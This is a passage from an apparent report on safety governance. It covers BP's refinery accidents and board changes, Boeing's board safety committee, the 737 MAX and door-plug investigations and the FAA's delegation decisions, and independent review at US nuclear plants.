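In both accidents, flammable liquid overflowed from a tower into a second vessel. Workers or equipment then released the liquid into the open, where its vapour ignited. In both, a level gauge calibrated for a different liquid gave a false reading, and no automatic system stopped the flow. BP had also had a warning about liquid in fuel gas in December 2005, less than nine months after Texas City, when an overfilled tower at its Whiting refinery sent liquid into the fuel gas system and flames shot out of two furnaces.

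The CSB concluded that BP had failed to apply what it should have learned from Texas City about overflowing vessels. By the time of the Toledo report, the agency had closed all the recommendations it made to BP after the Texas City explosion. Closing a recommendation shows that the company satisfied the agency at the time, but engineers designing a new unit ten years later may not remember why the recommendation mattered.

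In 2007 the Baker Panel found a weak safety culture at BP's Toledo refinery, which it blamed largely on poor morale and bad relations between managers and unionised workers. It recommended regular anonymous surveys of process safety culture at all of BP's US refineries. BP told the CSB that it was not aware of any such assessment at Toledo since the panel's own.

BP was not solely to blame for the missing safeguards. The CSB found that the industry had no good general guidance on preventing pressure vessels from overfilling, and asked the American Petroleum Institute to write some. But ExxonMobil had learned more from BP's Texas City accident in this respect than BP's own refinery had. After the accident, ExxonMobil noticed the same gap, developed its own method for assessing the risk, and found that 30 percent of the roughly 500 vessels it examined needed some further protection.

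Before the fire, BP had agreed to sell its half of the Toledo refinery, and it completed the sale in February 2023. The CSB addressed its recommendations to the new owner and two industry bodies, and none to BP. The agency also decided against recommending a programme of culture assessments because the refinery had changed hands, although BP still operated the refineries at Whiting and Cherry Point.

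### The function and the company by 2026

BP later organised some of its technical work very differently. Giovanni Cristofoli, who led a group called BP Solutions, told JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, that safety specialists now joined engineers and operations staff in temporary squads to solve particular problems. He said it did not matter which department a member formally reported to. The squads probably help BP find the causes of problems faster. But in Bly's function, the reporting line was the main protection for embedded specialists, and someone who shares a team's goals may find it harder to tell the team to stop.

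BP did keep some independent checking. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Lydia Balogun-Wilson FREng* describes a regional engineering authority at BP whose team independently checks that projects meet engineering standards and manage their risks.

The most senior safety job may also have dropped in rank. Bly and Fryar were both executive vice presidents who reported to the chief executive. A more recent BP safety page quotes Fuzzy Bitar, senior vice president for health, safety, environment and carbon. The lower title suggests that Bitar was not on the top management team, but it doesn't show who he reported to or what he could stop.

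New people now have the power to change these arrangements. In February 2025 the activist hedge fund Elliott Management took a stake in BP, adding to pressure on the company to improve its finances. Meg O'Neill became chief executive in April 2026 and inherited a strategy that put oil and gas ahead of renewable energy, according to Morningstar's *BP's New CEO to Outline Strategy as Balance Sheet Strengthens* (2026). She began simplifying the company's structure and put its UK North Sea assets up for sale.

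In May the board removed its chair, Albert Manifold, who had been driving an aggressive plan to cut costs and restructure the company. Investors worried that the plan would lose momentum (The Irish Times, *BP investors push for change at ‘mismanaged kingdom’*, 2026). O'Neill continued in a similar direction, saying in July that BP must cut costs and tighten its capital spending (The Irish Times, *BP CEO says company must sharpen financial discipline*, 2026).

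The board named Ian Tyler as chair in September, according to Euronews' *British energy giant BP names Ian Tyler as chair after boardroom turmoil* (2026). BP said Tyler wanted directors with "depth of experience, sector knowledge" and a commitment to long-term shareholder value. His first two appointments were Andrew Bonfield, former finance chief of the machinery maker Caterpillar, and Stuart Chambers, chair of the mining company Anglo American, according to Offshore Engineer's *BP Names Two Directors as Wider Board Overhaul Begins* (2026). Bonfield joined on 1 December, and Chambers is due to follow in January.

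None of this shows that BP has weakened its safety controls. Cutting costs can mean selling assets or removing layers of management that do nothing for safety. But BP also saved money when it dismantled Amoco's central safety structure, several years before the Texas City explosion. O'Neill is due to present her strategy in December 2026.

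## Boeing's board safety committee

Boeing's board, unlike BP's, had no safety committee before its disasters. When the first 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, none of the board's five standing committees was responsible for aircraft safety. The board began a temporary review after the second crash and created a permanent safety committee in August 2019.

### What the board lacked

Most of what is publicly known about Boeing's board in those years comes from a lawsuit. In June 2020, the New York State Comptroller, who runs a pension fund for public employees, and a Colorado police and firefighters' fund sued Boeing's directors and officers on the company's behalf. They had already obtained more than 44,100 documents from Boeing, including board minutes about the 737 MAX, under a Delaware law that lets shareholders inspect company records. Their *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (2020)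 alleged that the board had no tools to oversee safety and that Boeing had no mechanism for bringing concerns about the aircraft to directors.

In September 2021 a judge of Delaware's Court of Chancery let the main claim against the directors proceed. At that stage a court hears no witnesses. It assumes the shareholders' specific allegations are true and decides whether they would make a case. The account of the board in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2021) is therefore the shareholders' account, supported by the documents they had obtained.

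They alleged that the audit committee oversaw risk in general, but its charter did not mention airplane safety and it never discussed the safety of the 737 MAX before regulators grounded the aircraft. When the board approved the aircraft in 2011, no director asked whether fitting larger engines to an old design was safe, according to three people who were present. Middle managers handled employees' safety concerns through an internal Safety Review Board, which had no link to the directors. In the summer of 2018 a manager at the 737 factory told the head of the programme that he was hesitant to put his own family on a Boeing airplane, but no complaint of this kind reached the board.

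The board was also slow to act after the first crash. Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive, waited a week to write to the directors, then told them the fleet was safe and did not mention MCAS. The directors held their first call about the crash 25 days after it happened. Attendance was optional, and there are no minutes. In February 2019 the board decided to delay any investigation of its own, and the second aircraft crashed 13 days later.

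Muilenburg then added figures on lost workdays, recordable injuries and near misses to his monthly report to the board. These figures measure personal safety, not whether the aircraft were safe to fly.

The allegations based on the charter and the minutes are better supported because those are Boeing's own documents, whereas the claim that no complaint reached the board is inferred from the absence of complaints in the records. The directors argued that they had discussed safety, visited factories and tracked the FAA's certification of the aircraft. Zurn replied that a product can meet its regulator's requirements even if the board has no system of its own for monitoring safety. In the *Director Defendants' Motion for Clarification Pursuant to Court of Chancery Rule 59(f)*, the directors stressed that she had ruled on a partial record at an early stage. The two sides settled that November,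 so no trial tested the allegations.

### The 2019 review

On 4 April 2019 Boeing's board set up a temporary Committee on Airplane Policies and Processes to examine how the company designed and developed its aircraft. Some directors had already been asking for more attention to safety. In March Arthur Collins had proposed devoting an entire board meeting to quality. He pointed out that at Medtronic, the medical device maker he used to run, board meetings had begun with product safety, before finances. Boeing's board did not devote a whole meeting to quality, but in April it spent more than two hours on the 737 MAX and heard for the first time from the executives in charge of engineering and safety for commercial airplanes.

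The temporary committee held 18 fact-finding sessions with experts from inside and outside the company. In May it became the first board committee to formally request information about the causes of the crashes. The reviewers were Boeing directors, although the company called the review independent. The chair, Edmund Giambastiani, had been on the board since 2009, and according to the complaint he was the only director at more than half of the sessions.

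The review took five months. The full board adopted its six recommendations, which Boeing (2019) published in September:

1. Create a Product and Services Safety organization that reports to senior management and the board's safety committee, and investigates employees' concerns and cases of undue pressure. It would also oversee the delegated engineers, who are Boeing employees authorised to make certification findings for the FAA.
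2. Have engineers throughout the company report to the chief engineer, who reports to the chief executive.
3. Start a formal programme to collect past design data and lessons for use in new designs.
4. Send all reports of actual or potential safety problems to the chief engineer.
5. Work with airlines to re-examine assumptions about flight decks and pilot training.
6. Extend the work of Boeing's Safety Promotion Center from engineering and manufacturing to the whole company.

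The fifth recommendation most directly addressed the technical cause of the crashes, since Boeing had misjudged how fast pilots would respond to MCAS. The first, second and fourth changed who reported to whom, so that a warning like the factory manager's could reach the top of the company. As published, none of the six gave anyone new authority to stop production or a delivery.

### The permanent committee

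The Aerospace Safety Committee oversees the safety of Boeing's products from design to operation. Its first chair was Giambastiani, a retired admiral who had trained on nuclear submarines. The other members were Lynn Good, chief executive of the utility Duke Energy, and Lawrence Kellner, a former chief executive of Continental Airlines. They came from fields where safety failures can kill many people, but none had made a career of designing or building aircraft. All three had been directors before the crashes, and shareholders later sued them.

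In October 2019, Boeing separated the jobs of chairman and chief executive and promised to add a director with "deep safety experience" to the board's safety committee (Boeing, 2019). Admiral John Richardson joined the board that year. Like BP's Frank Bowman, he had run the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme.

By 2026 the original members had all left the committee. The *Proxy Statement* Boeing sent to shareholders before that year's annual meeting lists five members, all of whom became directors after the crashes. Besides Richardson, they are David Joyce, who ran the jet engine maker GE Aviation; Stayce Harris, a retired airline pilot and Air Force general; David Gitlin, chief executive of the manufacturer Carrier Global; and Bradley Tilden, former chief executive of Alaska Air Group. They are much better placed than the first three to recognise when a manager's figure measures the wrong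 thing.

The current *Aerospace Safety Committee Charter* (2025) requires Boeing's chief engineer and chief aerospace safety officer to make sure that every committee meeting covers significant safety events since the last one. At least twice a year, the committee reviews how Boeing handles employee reports from its "Speak Up" portal, along with the FAA's airworthiness directives, which require repairs or other action on unsafe aircraft. Members can meet privately with the executives responsible for safety, engineering, quality and manufacturing, and can hire outside experts at Boeing's expense.

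This gives the committee several ways to check what management tells it. But like most board safety committees, it has no authority to stop work, and the full board can remove any member at any time.

### The shareholder settlement

The court approved the settlement in March 2022. Insurers for the directors and executives paid Boeing $237.5 million, less legal fees, according to The Columbian's *Boeing board agrees to $237.5 million settlement of 737 MAX shareholder lawsuit*. Fox Business' *Boeing shareholders reach settlement in 737 MAX board oversight suit* reported that people familiar with the talks did not expect the directors to admit wrongdoing.

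Several of the settlement's governance terms covered changes Boeing had already made, such as creating the safety committee and separating the roles of chairman and chief executive. The settlement made these changes part of a court-approved agreement, so a later board could not quietly drop them.

The main new term was an ombudsperson, a neutral person who hears complaints from delegated engineers about interference with their work for the FAA. Boeing agreed to run the programme for five years, with the ombudsperson reporting to the chief aerospace safety officer, according to *The Boeing Company Shareholder Derivative Litigation*, a page by Lieff Cabraser, one of the shareholders' law firms. Engineers might doubt the ombudsperson's independence because the role reports to an executive. The committee's charter partly addresses this concern by giving directors a say in choosing and removing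 the ombudsperson and requiring them to hold a review with that person at least once a year. Boeing set up the programme in 2022, so its commitment could end as early as 2027.

Boeing also agreed to add a director with safety experience within a year, and to have at least three directors with knowledge of aviation, engineering or product safety oversight. The three-director minimum is still in Boeing's *Corporate Governance Principles*. The requirement is weak because an engineer from the computer chip industry would count towards the three. In practice the board goes well beyond it. The 2026 proxy statement lists six of the 12 directors as having in-depth aerospace expertise and eight as having safety expertise.

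### What the committee heard before January 2024

In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because Boeing workers had not reinstalled its bolts. Shareholders sued again, and their suit made more of the board's papers public. The same judge dismissed the suit in August 2026.

The ruling by Zurn (2026) in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* describes a very different board from the one in the first case. The safety committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. It received a register of safety and quality risks, reports of in-service incidents, updates on the company's safety management system, and special reports on problems such as rework (the repair of earlier defects). The full board discussed airplane safety at every meeting. After the door plug accident, the committee met within a day and twice more the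 following week, and it planned for some members to join a factory inspection.

Directors had also heard about weaknesses in production. Boeing's workers "stamp" each manufacturing step to certify that it is complete, and some had been stamping incorrectly. Management repeatedly told the safety and audit committees about the problem and described its efforts to fix it through training, new tools and analysis of root causes. Yet the audit committee's compliance report for 2023 stated that the problem had held steady since 2021 and that these efforts had not yet shown "meaningful improvement".

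The compliance reports for 2022 and 2023 also mentioned letters of investigation from the FAA. The shareholders said some of these letters concerned missing records of parts that workers had removed, which was one of the failures behind the accident. But they could not show that directors knew what the letters were about.

Zurn called such reports "yellow flags" at most, because they described general risks or problems that management was already working on. The shareholders had filled 95 pages with reports that they considered warnings, and Boeing's side replied that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is". This was a good legal argument, and it also described a practical problem for the committee. The directors had heard almost nothing about airplane safety before 2019, but by 2023 they heard so much that they had to judge which problems management was failing to fix.

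Delaware law holds directors liable for poor oversight only if they acted in bad faith, for example by making no real attempt to set up a reporting system or by knowingly ignoring the information it produced. A committee that read every report but accepted every assurance too easily could still win in court, so the dismissal does not show that the directors judged well. The ruling is stronger evidence that the reports reached them, since the shareholders' own complaint quoted the reports at length.

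### Safety in executives' pay

After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress ordered an expert review of Boeing's safety management. The panel published its findings in 2024 as the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*. Most of the report concerns the company below board level, where the panel found a disconnect between senior managers and other employees on safety culture. Section 3.7 covers the board, using Boeing's 2023 proxy statement.

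According to that document, which mentioned product safety often, the safety committee advised on safety measures for executives' bonuses. The panel found that operational performance made up 15 percent of the company score that helped set annual bonuses for 2022, and that product safety contributed a third of that, or five percentage points. The total score came to 116 percent of target, so product safety accounted for about 4 percent of it. For long-term awards, executives had to complete training in the safety management system.

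An executive team that scored zero on product safety would therefore have lost very little of its bonus under the formula. But the board had other ways to penalise executives. A rule it adopted in 2020 let it take back incentive pay from those whose misconduct or negligent supervision compromised safety, and the committee advised on each executive's safety performance.

Section 3.7 is a limited test of the committee because it examines what the board told shareholders, not how the committee handled any particular danger. Only one of the FAA panel's more than 250 interviews was with a director.

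Later filings show that the committee met 16 times in 2025, up from about nine times a year in the period that the second lawsuit covered. No other board committee met as often, and the full board met nine times. According to the 2026 proxy statement, the committee oversaw a safety and quality plan that tracks six measures of the production system, including hours of rework per airplane, parts shortages, and unfinished jobs on aircraft leaving the assembly line. These leading indicators are a far better guide to the condition of Boeing's aircraft than the injury figures that Muilenburg sent the board in 2019.

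### What outsiders cannot see

The committee's minutes are private. Boeing's filings list the subjects the committee reviewed and how often it met, but they do not show whether a director ever rejected management's explanation of a problem or asked for slower production. Boeing's annual public safety report comes from the chief aerospace safety officer, who is an executive. BP's board committee, by contrast, was to base its public reports on Duane Wilson's assessments.

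Shareholders can demand board papers under Delaware law, but both of these lawsuits followed accidents. Even then, the papers may not answer the most important question, which is whether the safety committee prompted management's decisions. In 2022, for example, Boeing moved its target date for building 38 of its 737s a month from the end of that year to mid-2023. The presentation announcing the delay listed quality and staffing among the risks and attributed the decision to management. The ruling doesn't show whether the safety committee had asked for the delay.

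## Boeing's safety organization and the engineers who act for the regulator

Boeing's board safety committee relies on people lower in the company to find and report problems. In September 2019 Dennis Muilenburg, then chief executive, gave much of this work to the Product and Services Safety organization, which the board had recommended creating. He also put it in charge of the delegated engineers, who make certification findings for the FAA.

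### How the parts fit together

Boeing (2019) announced that Beth Pasztor, who had worked there for 34 years, would lead the department. She reported to both Greg Hyslop, the chief engineer, and the board's safety committee, so she could go to the directors if Hyslop did not act on a problem. Mark Bly, who held the equivalent job at BP, reported to the chief executive.

Pasztor's staff investigated employees' concerns and oversaw the safety review boards, the internal panels that judge whether a problem makes an aircraft unsafe. Senior leaders, including Hyslop and the heads of Boeing's businesses, now led these boards. Unlike BP, which had announced that its safety function could intervene in operations, Boeing announced no comparable power for Pasztor's department over production or deliveries.

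In 2021 Boeing created a chief aerospace safety officer, who reports to the chief engineer and briefs the board committee. The engineers who act for the regulator moved into this officer's organization, separate from the design engineers whose work they judge.

The safety management system was supposed to connect all of this, but Boeing was slow to adopt one. In 2009 it told the FAA that the benefits to its own organization were "expected to be small". In 2015 it promised to introduce a system as part of a settlement over alleged quality and certification lapses, but the system did not become operational until June 2021. It was still voluntary then, and the FAA did not audit it.

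The delegated engineers have more direct power. There are more than 1,000 of them, including inspectors and administrators, and they approve designs, witness tests and check that parts match the approved drawings. While doing this work, they are legally separate from Boeing and must follow FAA policy. If a delegated engineer refuses to make a finding, Boeing has to fix the problem or persuade the FAA to overrule the refusal. They therefore have the clearest stop authority of anyone at Boeing, but Boeing pays them and decides their promotions.

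### What happens to a report

Suppose a mechanic notices that colleagues keep removing parts from aircraft without recording it. She can report this confidentially through Speak Up, an online portal that Boeing launched in 2019. The safety staff should then assign someone to investigate, and a serious hazard should get a formal risk assessment. Executives can order a fix, and the mechanic should be told the outcome. The board committee reviews how the company handles such reports.

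The FAA's expert panel, which reported in February 2024, found problems at most of these steps. Employees did not understand which of several reporting systems to use, and many doubted that Speak Up would keep them anonymous. They preferred to tell their managers, which may get an individual problem fixed quickly. But managers did not consistently enter these reports in the safety management system, so nobody may notice when several mechanics report the same problem to different managers.

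When a mechanic used the portal, Boeing could assign the investigation to a manager in the same reporting chain, who might also decide on pay, promotion and discipline. The company also did not consistently tell people what it had done about their reports.

### How the panel tested the system

The panel worked for a year from March 2023. Its members read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and analysed seven surveys by the company and two of its unions. They also held more than 250 interviews, each at least an hour long, with FAA staff and with Boeing employees from the factory floor to the boardroom. The Boeing interviews took place at six company sites or online. The panel made 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

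The evidence has some weaknesses. The panel relied mainly on qualitative methods. Nondisclosure agreements kept Boeing's proprietary information out of the report, so outsiders cannot check many of the findings against the documents. Some employees also mentioned that Boeing's lawyers had briefed them before their interviews, but this would more likely make them guarded than critical, and the panel still heard a lot of criticism.

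#### Managers and staff

Boeing's senior managers often talked about safety culture, but their staff understood it much less well, and many did not know about the company's programme or its purpose. Tracy Dillinger of NASA, one of three expert panel members who testified to a Senate committee, said that in one survey 95 percent of respondents did not know who Boeing's chief of safety was (Cantwell, 2024, *Hearing on FAA Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Expert Panel Report*).

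Another member was Javier de Luis, an aerospace lecturer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology whose sister died in one of the 737 MAX crashes. He said interviewers got "the deer in the headlights" when they asked employees which safety measure they were working towards. The employees could name production measures.

In August 2023, Boeing changed its policy from calling safety its "top priority" to saying "safety is our foundation". The panel asked for evidence of this commitment, but the documents, surveys and interviews did not show one that matched Boeing's description.

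#### Confusing procedures

Boeing's written procedures followed the international and American frameworks for safety management systems. De Luis compared this to giving a learner driver the statute book instead of the driver's manual. The procedures set out the duties of safety specialists, but most other employees had to infer their own. Boeing revised its main manual between 2022 and 2023 and described the changes only as "Major Rewrite". It also kept its older safety processes alongside the new system, and the panel could not tell which measures belonged to the old processes and which to the new system.

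A more serious gap was that the procedures explained in detail how to assess a decision about a product, but not how to identify business decisions that might affect safety. A manager could therefore follow them without asking whether a hiring drive or a faster production schedule needed a risk assessment.

The panel did find that Boeing's annual safety training had improved, from an academic course in 2021 to one built on realistic scenarios in 2023. However, the company tracked how many people finished the training but not what they learned. Boeing had also trained employees to explain the system to their own work groups, but staff in all kinds of jobs doubted that the system would last.

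#### Pay, furloughs and delegated engineers

The panel thought that moving the delegated engineers away from the design groups had reduced the opportunities for interference but not removed them, "particularly with regards to salary and furlough ranking". A supervisor who wants an aircraft approved can put pressure on an engineer without ordering them to sign, by giving a lower rating that may lead months later to a smaller raise or a worse place on the list for unpaid leave. This would be hard to prove, and other engineers might conclude that refusing to sign would hurt them too.

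Some delegated engineers told the panel that their leaders had treated them differently, or changed their assignments, after a dispute. Company supervisors with power over pay and careers also took part in the annual audits of delegated engineers' FAA work. Some engineers had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones. The panel asked Boeing for figures showing whether the protections worked, but Boeing supplied none.

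The FAA did not always support these engineers either. Its staff described cases in which FAA managers overruled both a delegated engineer and the FAA's oversight team by making agreements with Boeing without consulting them.

Boeing had created an ombudsperson for delegated engineers in 2022. The panel also wanted an outside party to see employees' reports. It recommended a type of programme, common at airlines, in which the company, the union and the regulator jointly receive safety reports and protect the people who make them. Boeing already had one with its machinists' union in Washington state, but not at all its sites. De Luis argued that if enough people had seen the design of MCAS, the flight-control software involved in both crashes, someone would have objected. Cantwell replied that whistleblowers had objected and nobody listened. A three-party programme makes it harder for one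 manager to suppress a report, but the FAA still has to act on what it receives.

On the day of that hearing, the Boeing whistleblower Sam Salehpour testified that he had been told "frankly, to shut up" after raising quality concerns for three years, Fortune reported.

### The door plug

On 5 January 2024, as the panel was finishing its work, a door plug came out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX climbing after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. Eight people had minor injuries, and the two seats nearest the hole were empty. The fullest account is *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

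#### Two days in September

The fuselage had arrived at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, with the plug bolted in place. Boeing staff then found five faulty rivets beside the plug. To let a supplier's workers replace them, someone at Boeing had to take out four bolts and open the plug. Boeing's rules required a removal record, which would have listed the steps for putting the bolts back and called for an inspection afterwards, but nobody created one.

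Someone opened the plug on or about 18 September 2023, while the only member of the door team with experience of the job was on leave. Someone closed it the next day without refitting the bolts, during a shift when nobody from the door team was working. A photograph that employees exchanged that evening shows the plug shut without its bolts. On 20 September an inspector signed off the work in that area after checking that the rivet paperwork was complete, which did not involve looking at the aircraft. Insulation and wall panels then hid the plug. Over later flights it moved upwards by fractions of an inch until it came free.

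The NTSB never learned who opened or closed the plug. Nobody it interviewed said they knew.

#### Ten years of warnings

Boeing had known for at least ten years that workers were not following the rules on removing parts, so a lack of information does not explain the accident. From January 2019 to April 2024, employees sent 35 Speak Up reports about the procedure. It also came up in 16 compliance cases with the FAA between 2018 and 2023, nine of which Boeing had disclosed itself.

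Boeing's fixes did not work. The company revised the procedure 11 times between 2013 and 2023, and from 2020 it sent 12 alerts reminding staff about it. A Boeing vice president said the company added clarifications when people misunderstood a rule, and the procedure became more complicated over time. By 2023 it was more than 50 pages long and had more exceptions than instructions on when to create a record. The NTSB concluded that it was too unclear for factory staff to use reliably.

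Boeing's new safety staff opened a formal risk assessment of parts removals in June 2023, three months before someone opened the door plug, but had not finished it when the accident happened. Boeing was still extending its safety management system to the 737 production line and expected to finish in 2025, ten years after it first promised the FAA such a system. The accident is therefore stronger evidence that Boeing introduced the system slowly than that the idea behind it is flawed.

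The workforce had also changed. Boeing cut production after the 737 MAX crashes and again in the pandemic, then hired quickly from 2022, including many people who had never worked in manufacturing. The head of the 737 programme estimated that 25 to 30 percent of employees had more than ten years' experience, down from nearly 50 percent a decade earlier. Boeing did not formally assess the risk of this change, and its procedures did not cover this kind of business decision.

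The NTSB interviewed 15 factory workers, inspectors, front-line managers and contractors, and none could explain what a safety management system was. Most thought "safety culture" meant preventing workplace injuries. BP's managers had similarly judged safety at Texas City by its injury rate.

#### The FAA's part

FAA inspectors recorded 68 alleged violations at Renton in the year to September 2023. They did not specifically mention the procedure for removing parts in any of them, although the agency had dealt with the 16 compliance cases and accepted each of Boeing's fixes. The FAA's planning software could not reliably identify recurring problems, and the agency normally destroyed enforcement records after five years. The NTSB blamed the accident on Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight, and named the FAA's ineffective oversight as a contributing cause. Its chair, Jennifer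 Homendy, said the deficiencies "should have been evident" to both Boeing and the FAA, according to CBS News.

The NTSB decided it had too little evidence to judge whether pressure on the production line had played a part in the accident. It had prepared a survey of Boeing's safety culture for October 2024, but cancelled it because a strike stopped production for seven weeks. In interviews, most production staff said they were comfortable raising concerns with their managers, while a few feared reprisals. The NTSB recommended that the FAA convene an independent panel to review Boeing's safety culture.

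#### What Boeing changed

After the accident, Boeing allowed only staff with extra training to start a removal record. New members of the door team had to perform each of their tasks ten times under supervision. The company also designed extra retention devices for the plug, and workers would not be able to fit the wall panels unless these were engaged.

The most promising change was a rule Boeing called "move ready". A 737 cannot move to the next position in the factory until workers complete certain jobs, unless staff assess the risk of moving it and plan how to manage that risk. At BP's Toledo refinery, everyone had the right to stop work, but nobody used it in time. Under Boeing's rule, the aircraft stays where it is by default, so no mechanic has to confront a manager to stop it. The rule could still fail if managers came to treat the risk assessment as a formality.

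### The FAA's restrictions, 2024 to 2026

The FAA grounded all 737-9 aircraft, the version in the accident, until operators had inspected their door plugs. It also stopped Boeing from expanding 737 MAX production, and Aero Corner's *FAA Will Let Boeing Resume Certifying Its Own 737 MAX and 787* puts the limit at 38 aircraft a month. The FAA sent more inspectors to the factories, and its leaders met Boeing weekly to review progress. The expert panel had proposed giving Boeing six months to produce a plan for carrying out the panel's recommendations, but the FAA gave it 90 days.

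In September 2025 the agency proposed a fine of $3.1 million, the most the law allowed. It cited hundreds of quality violations at Renton and at the Kansas plant of Spirit AeroSystems, which makes 737 fuselages. It also found that a Boeing employee had pressured a delegated engineer to approve an aircraft that did not meet the standards. The restructuring was supposed to prevent such pressure. Boeing paid in January 2026, but the payment became public only in September, according to *Boeing’s $3.1 Million FAA Fine Payment Went Undisclosed* (Ryan, 2026).

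The production cap was probably a stronger incentive than the fine because it limited how many aircraft Boeing could sell. The FAA lifted the cap in October 2025. Separately, federal prosecutors pursued Boeing over what it had told the FAA about the 737 MAX.

By then the FAA had also started to return Boeing's power to issue airworthiness certificates. Every new aircraft needs one before delivery to confirm that it is safe to operate. According to the magazine Airways, this is separate from approving the design. The FAA had removed the power for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022, although Boeing's delegated engineers kept other duties.

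Starting on 29 September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft in alternate weeks. FAA (2025) said the arrangement would free its inspectors to do more surveillance of production. On 20 July 2026, the agency let Boeing issue the certificates for all new aircraft of both models.

### Reasons for and against returning the power

FAA (2026) based the July decision on eight months of results, in which its inspectors and Boeing's delegated engineers made comparable findings about production quality in their respective weeks. The agency also said its inspectors could now spend more time finding risks earlier in production.

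The door plug accident supports the second reason. FAA staff were issuing the certificates for all new 737 MAX aircraft in 2023, including the one that left Renton without its door plug bolts. Wall panels covered the plug by the final check, so an inspector on the factory floor in September would have had a much better chance of seeing the problem than one at the end of the line.

The same accident makes the eight-month comparison less convincing, because two teams can agree and both miss a hidden fault. Boeing's staff also knew which weeks were theirs and that the FAA was comparing the results, so they had a strong reason to be careful. The FAA published no figures, and the comparison will be harder to repeat without alternating weeks.

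The comparison also does not show whether a delegated engineer can refuse to sign without facing retaliation. The expert panel was concerned about salaries and furlough rankings, and the fine confirmed that at least one engineer had been pressured. In May 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's overall delegation for three years. Neither Boeing nor the FAA has published evidence that delegated engineers are now better protected than when the panel interviewed them.

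The FAA also acted before some of the other safeguards were due. Boeing's safety management system does not become mandatory until 2027. In October 2024 the Transportation Department's inspector general criticised how the FAA planned its audits of Boeing and tracked recurring problems, and the FAA set itself deadlines as late as March 2028 for improvement.

On 2 November 2026 the FAA ordered inspections of fuel tank sealant on certain 787s because Boeing had no records confirming that workers had checked it during production. Faulty sealant could let lightning ignite the fuel. *FAA Orders 787 Inspections Over Missing Boeing Records* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the order covers 60 US-registered aircraft and takes effect on 7 December. As with the door plug, Boeing could not show that someone had done a safety check. But the FAA confirmed that Boeing now does these inspections on other 787s during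 production, so the order is mainly evidence about Boeing's past work.

Boeing now wants to build aircraft faster. Claims Journal's *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026) called progress on factory quality and regulators' trust crucial to raising production and deliveries. In November the FAA added the 737 to the production certificate for Boeing's factory in Everett, Washington, where the company has opened a new assembly line. The agency still has to finish an audit before Boeing can deliver aircraft from that line, according to Johnsson and Ostrower's *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (2026). The last time Boeing increased production quickly, it did not assess how an inexperienced workforce would affect quality.

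On balance, the FAA had good reason to move its inspectors away from the final check, but it has given much less evidence on whether Boeing's engineers can resist pressure when deliveries are late. The inspector general has announced a new audit of how the agency oversees Boeing, other manufacturers and their suppliers, as the German aviation site airliners.de reported in *US-Verkehrsministerium lässt FAA-Aufsicht über Boeing untersuchen* (2026). The audit will cover the FAA's recently revised method for deciding which manufacturers pose the most risk.

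## Independent review at US nuclear utilities

American nuclear plants have more layers of independent review than BP or Boeing had before their disasters. A utility's staff check one another's work, outside experts visit its plants, and inspectors come from both the federal regulator and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry founded after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Yet in March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, down to a thin inner lining. The plant had nearly all of these reviews in place, and signs of a leak had been visible for years.

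### The layers around a plant

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects American plants, but the company that holds the licence has the primary responsibility for safety, as NRC's *The United States of America Seventh National Report for the Convention* (2016) explains. Six groups typically check how the company carries out that responsibility:

1. An onsite review committee of the plant's own managers and engineers examines changes to equipment and procedures and advises the plant manager.
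2. Quality assurance staff, who work for the utility but not for the plant manager, audit work against federal and company requirements.
3. An offsite review committee, also called a nuclear safety review board, brings in experts from outside the plant's management to advise senior executives.
4. At many utilities, a nuclear committee of the board of directors oversees the plants on behalf of the whole board.
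5. INPO inspects and rates every plant.
6. The NRC inspects plants, keeps its own inspectors on site and can order a reactor to shut down.

The first four belong to the utility and mostly give advice. INPO has no legal power either, but it can embarrass a chief executive in front of other chief executives. Only the NRC can compel a utility to act.

### How an offsite review committee works

The offsite committee is the closest nuclear equivalent of Duane Wilson, the expert BP's board hired after Texas City. But the committee has several members, has no end date, and covers the plant's safety in general rather than a fixed list of recommendations.

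Holtec International, which owns the Palisades plant in Michigan, describes its review board as a group of senior technical experts and executives from inside and outside the company. The board examines safety culture, serious events, equipment failures, proposed changes to the plant's design or licence, and the corrective action programme, which the plant uses to record and fix problems. It reports directly to senior executives, so a plant manager cannot edit its findings first.

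For decades, these rules came from the NRC's standard licence conditions, which set out who could sit on the committee, what it had to review and how often it had to meet. After a plant's first year, the committee had to meet at least once every six months. A quorum was usually the chair and at least four members, and only a minority of the quorum could be people responsible for running the plant. The committee had to review, among other things, proposed licence changes, violations, significant operating problems and the minutes of the onsite committee.

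Members also visit the plant to watch work and interview staff. Some committees divide the work by subject. One Palisades member previously chaired a maintenance subcommittee for the plants of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility. Someone who has run other plants can recognise that a problem the staff have grown used to would be unacceptable elsewhere.

However, members are part-time and see the plant for a few days at a time, and the utility chooses and pays them. Members also cannot give orders. INPO's *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture* (2004) states that review boards and outside advisers provide information, but managers must remain "the only source of direction". If a committee could overrule the plant manager, operators might be unsure whose instructions to follow, and managers could blame the committee for their own decisions. But without that power,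 a committee cannot make executives act on a correct warning.

### Internal oversight in Britain

The British nuclear industry's *Independent Oversight* (Safety Directors Forum, 2024, updated March 2025) gives detailed advice on how a company's internal reviewers should work. The advice is voluntary, but it draws on the practice of British nuclear companies and on guidance from INPO and international bodies.

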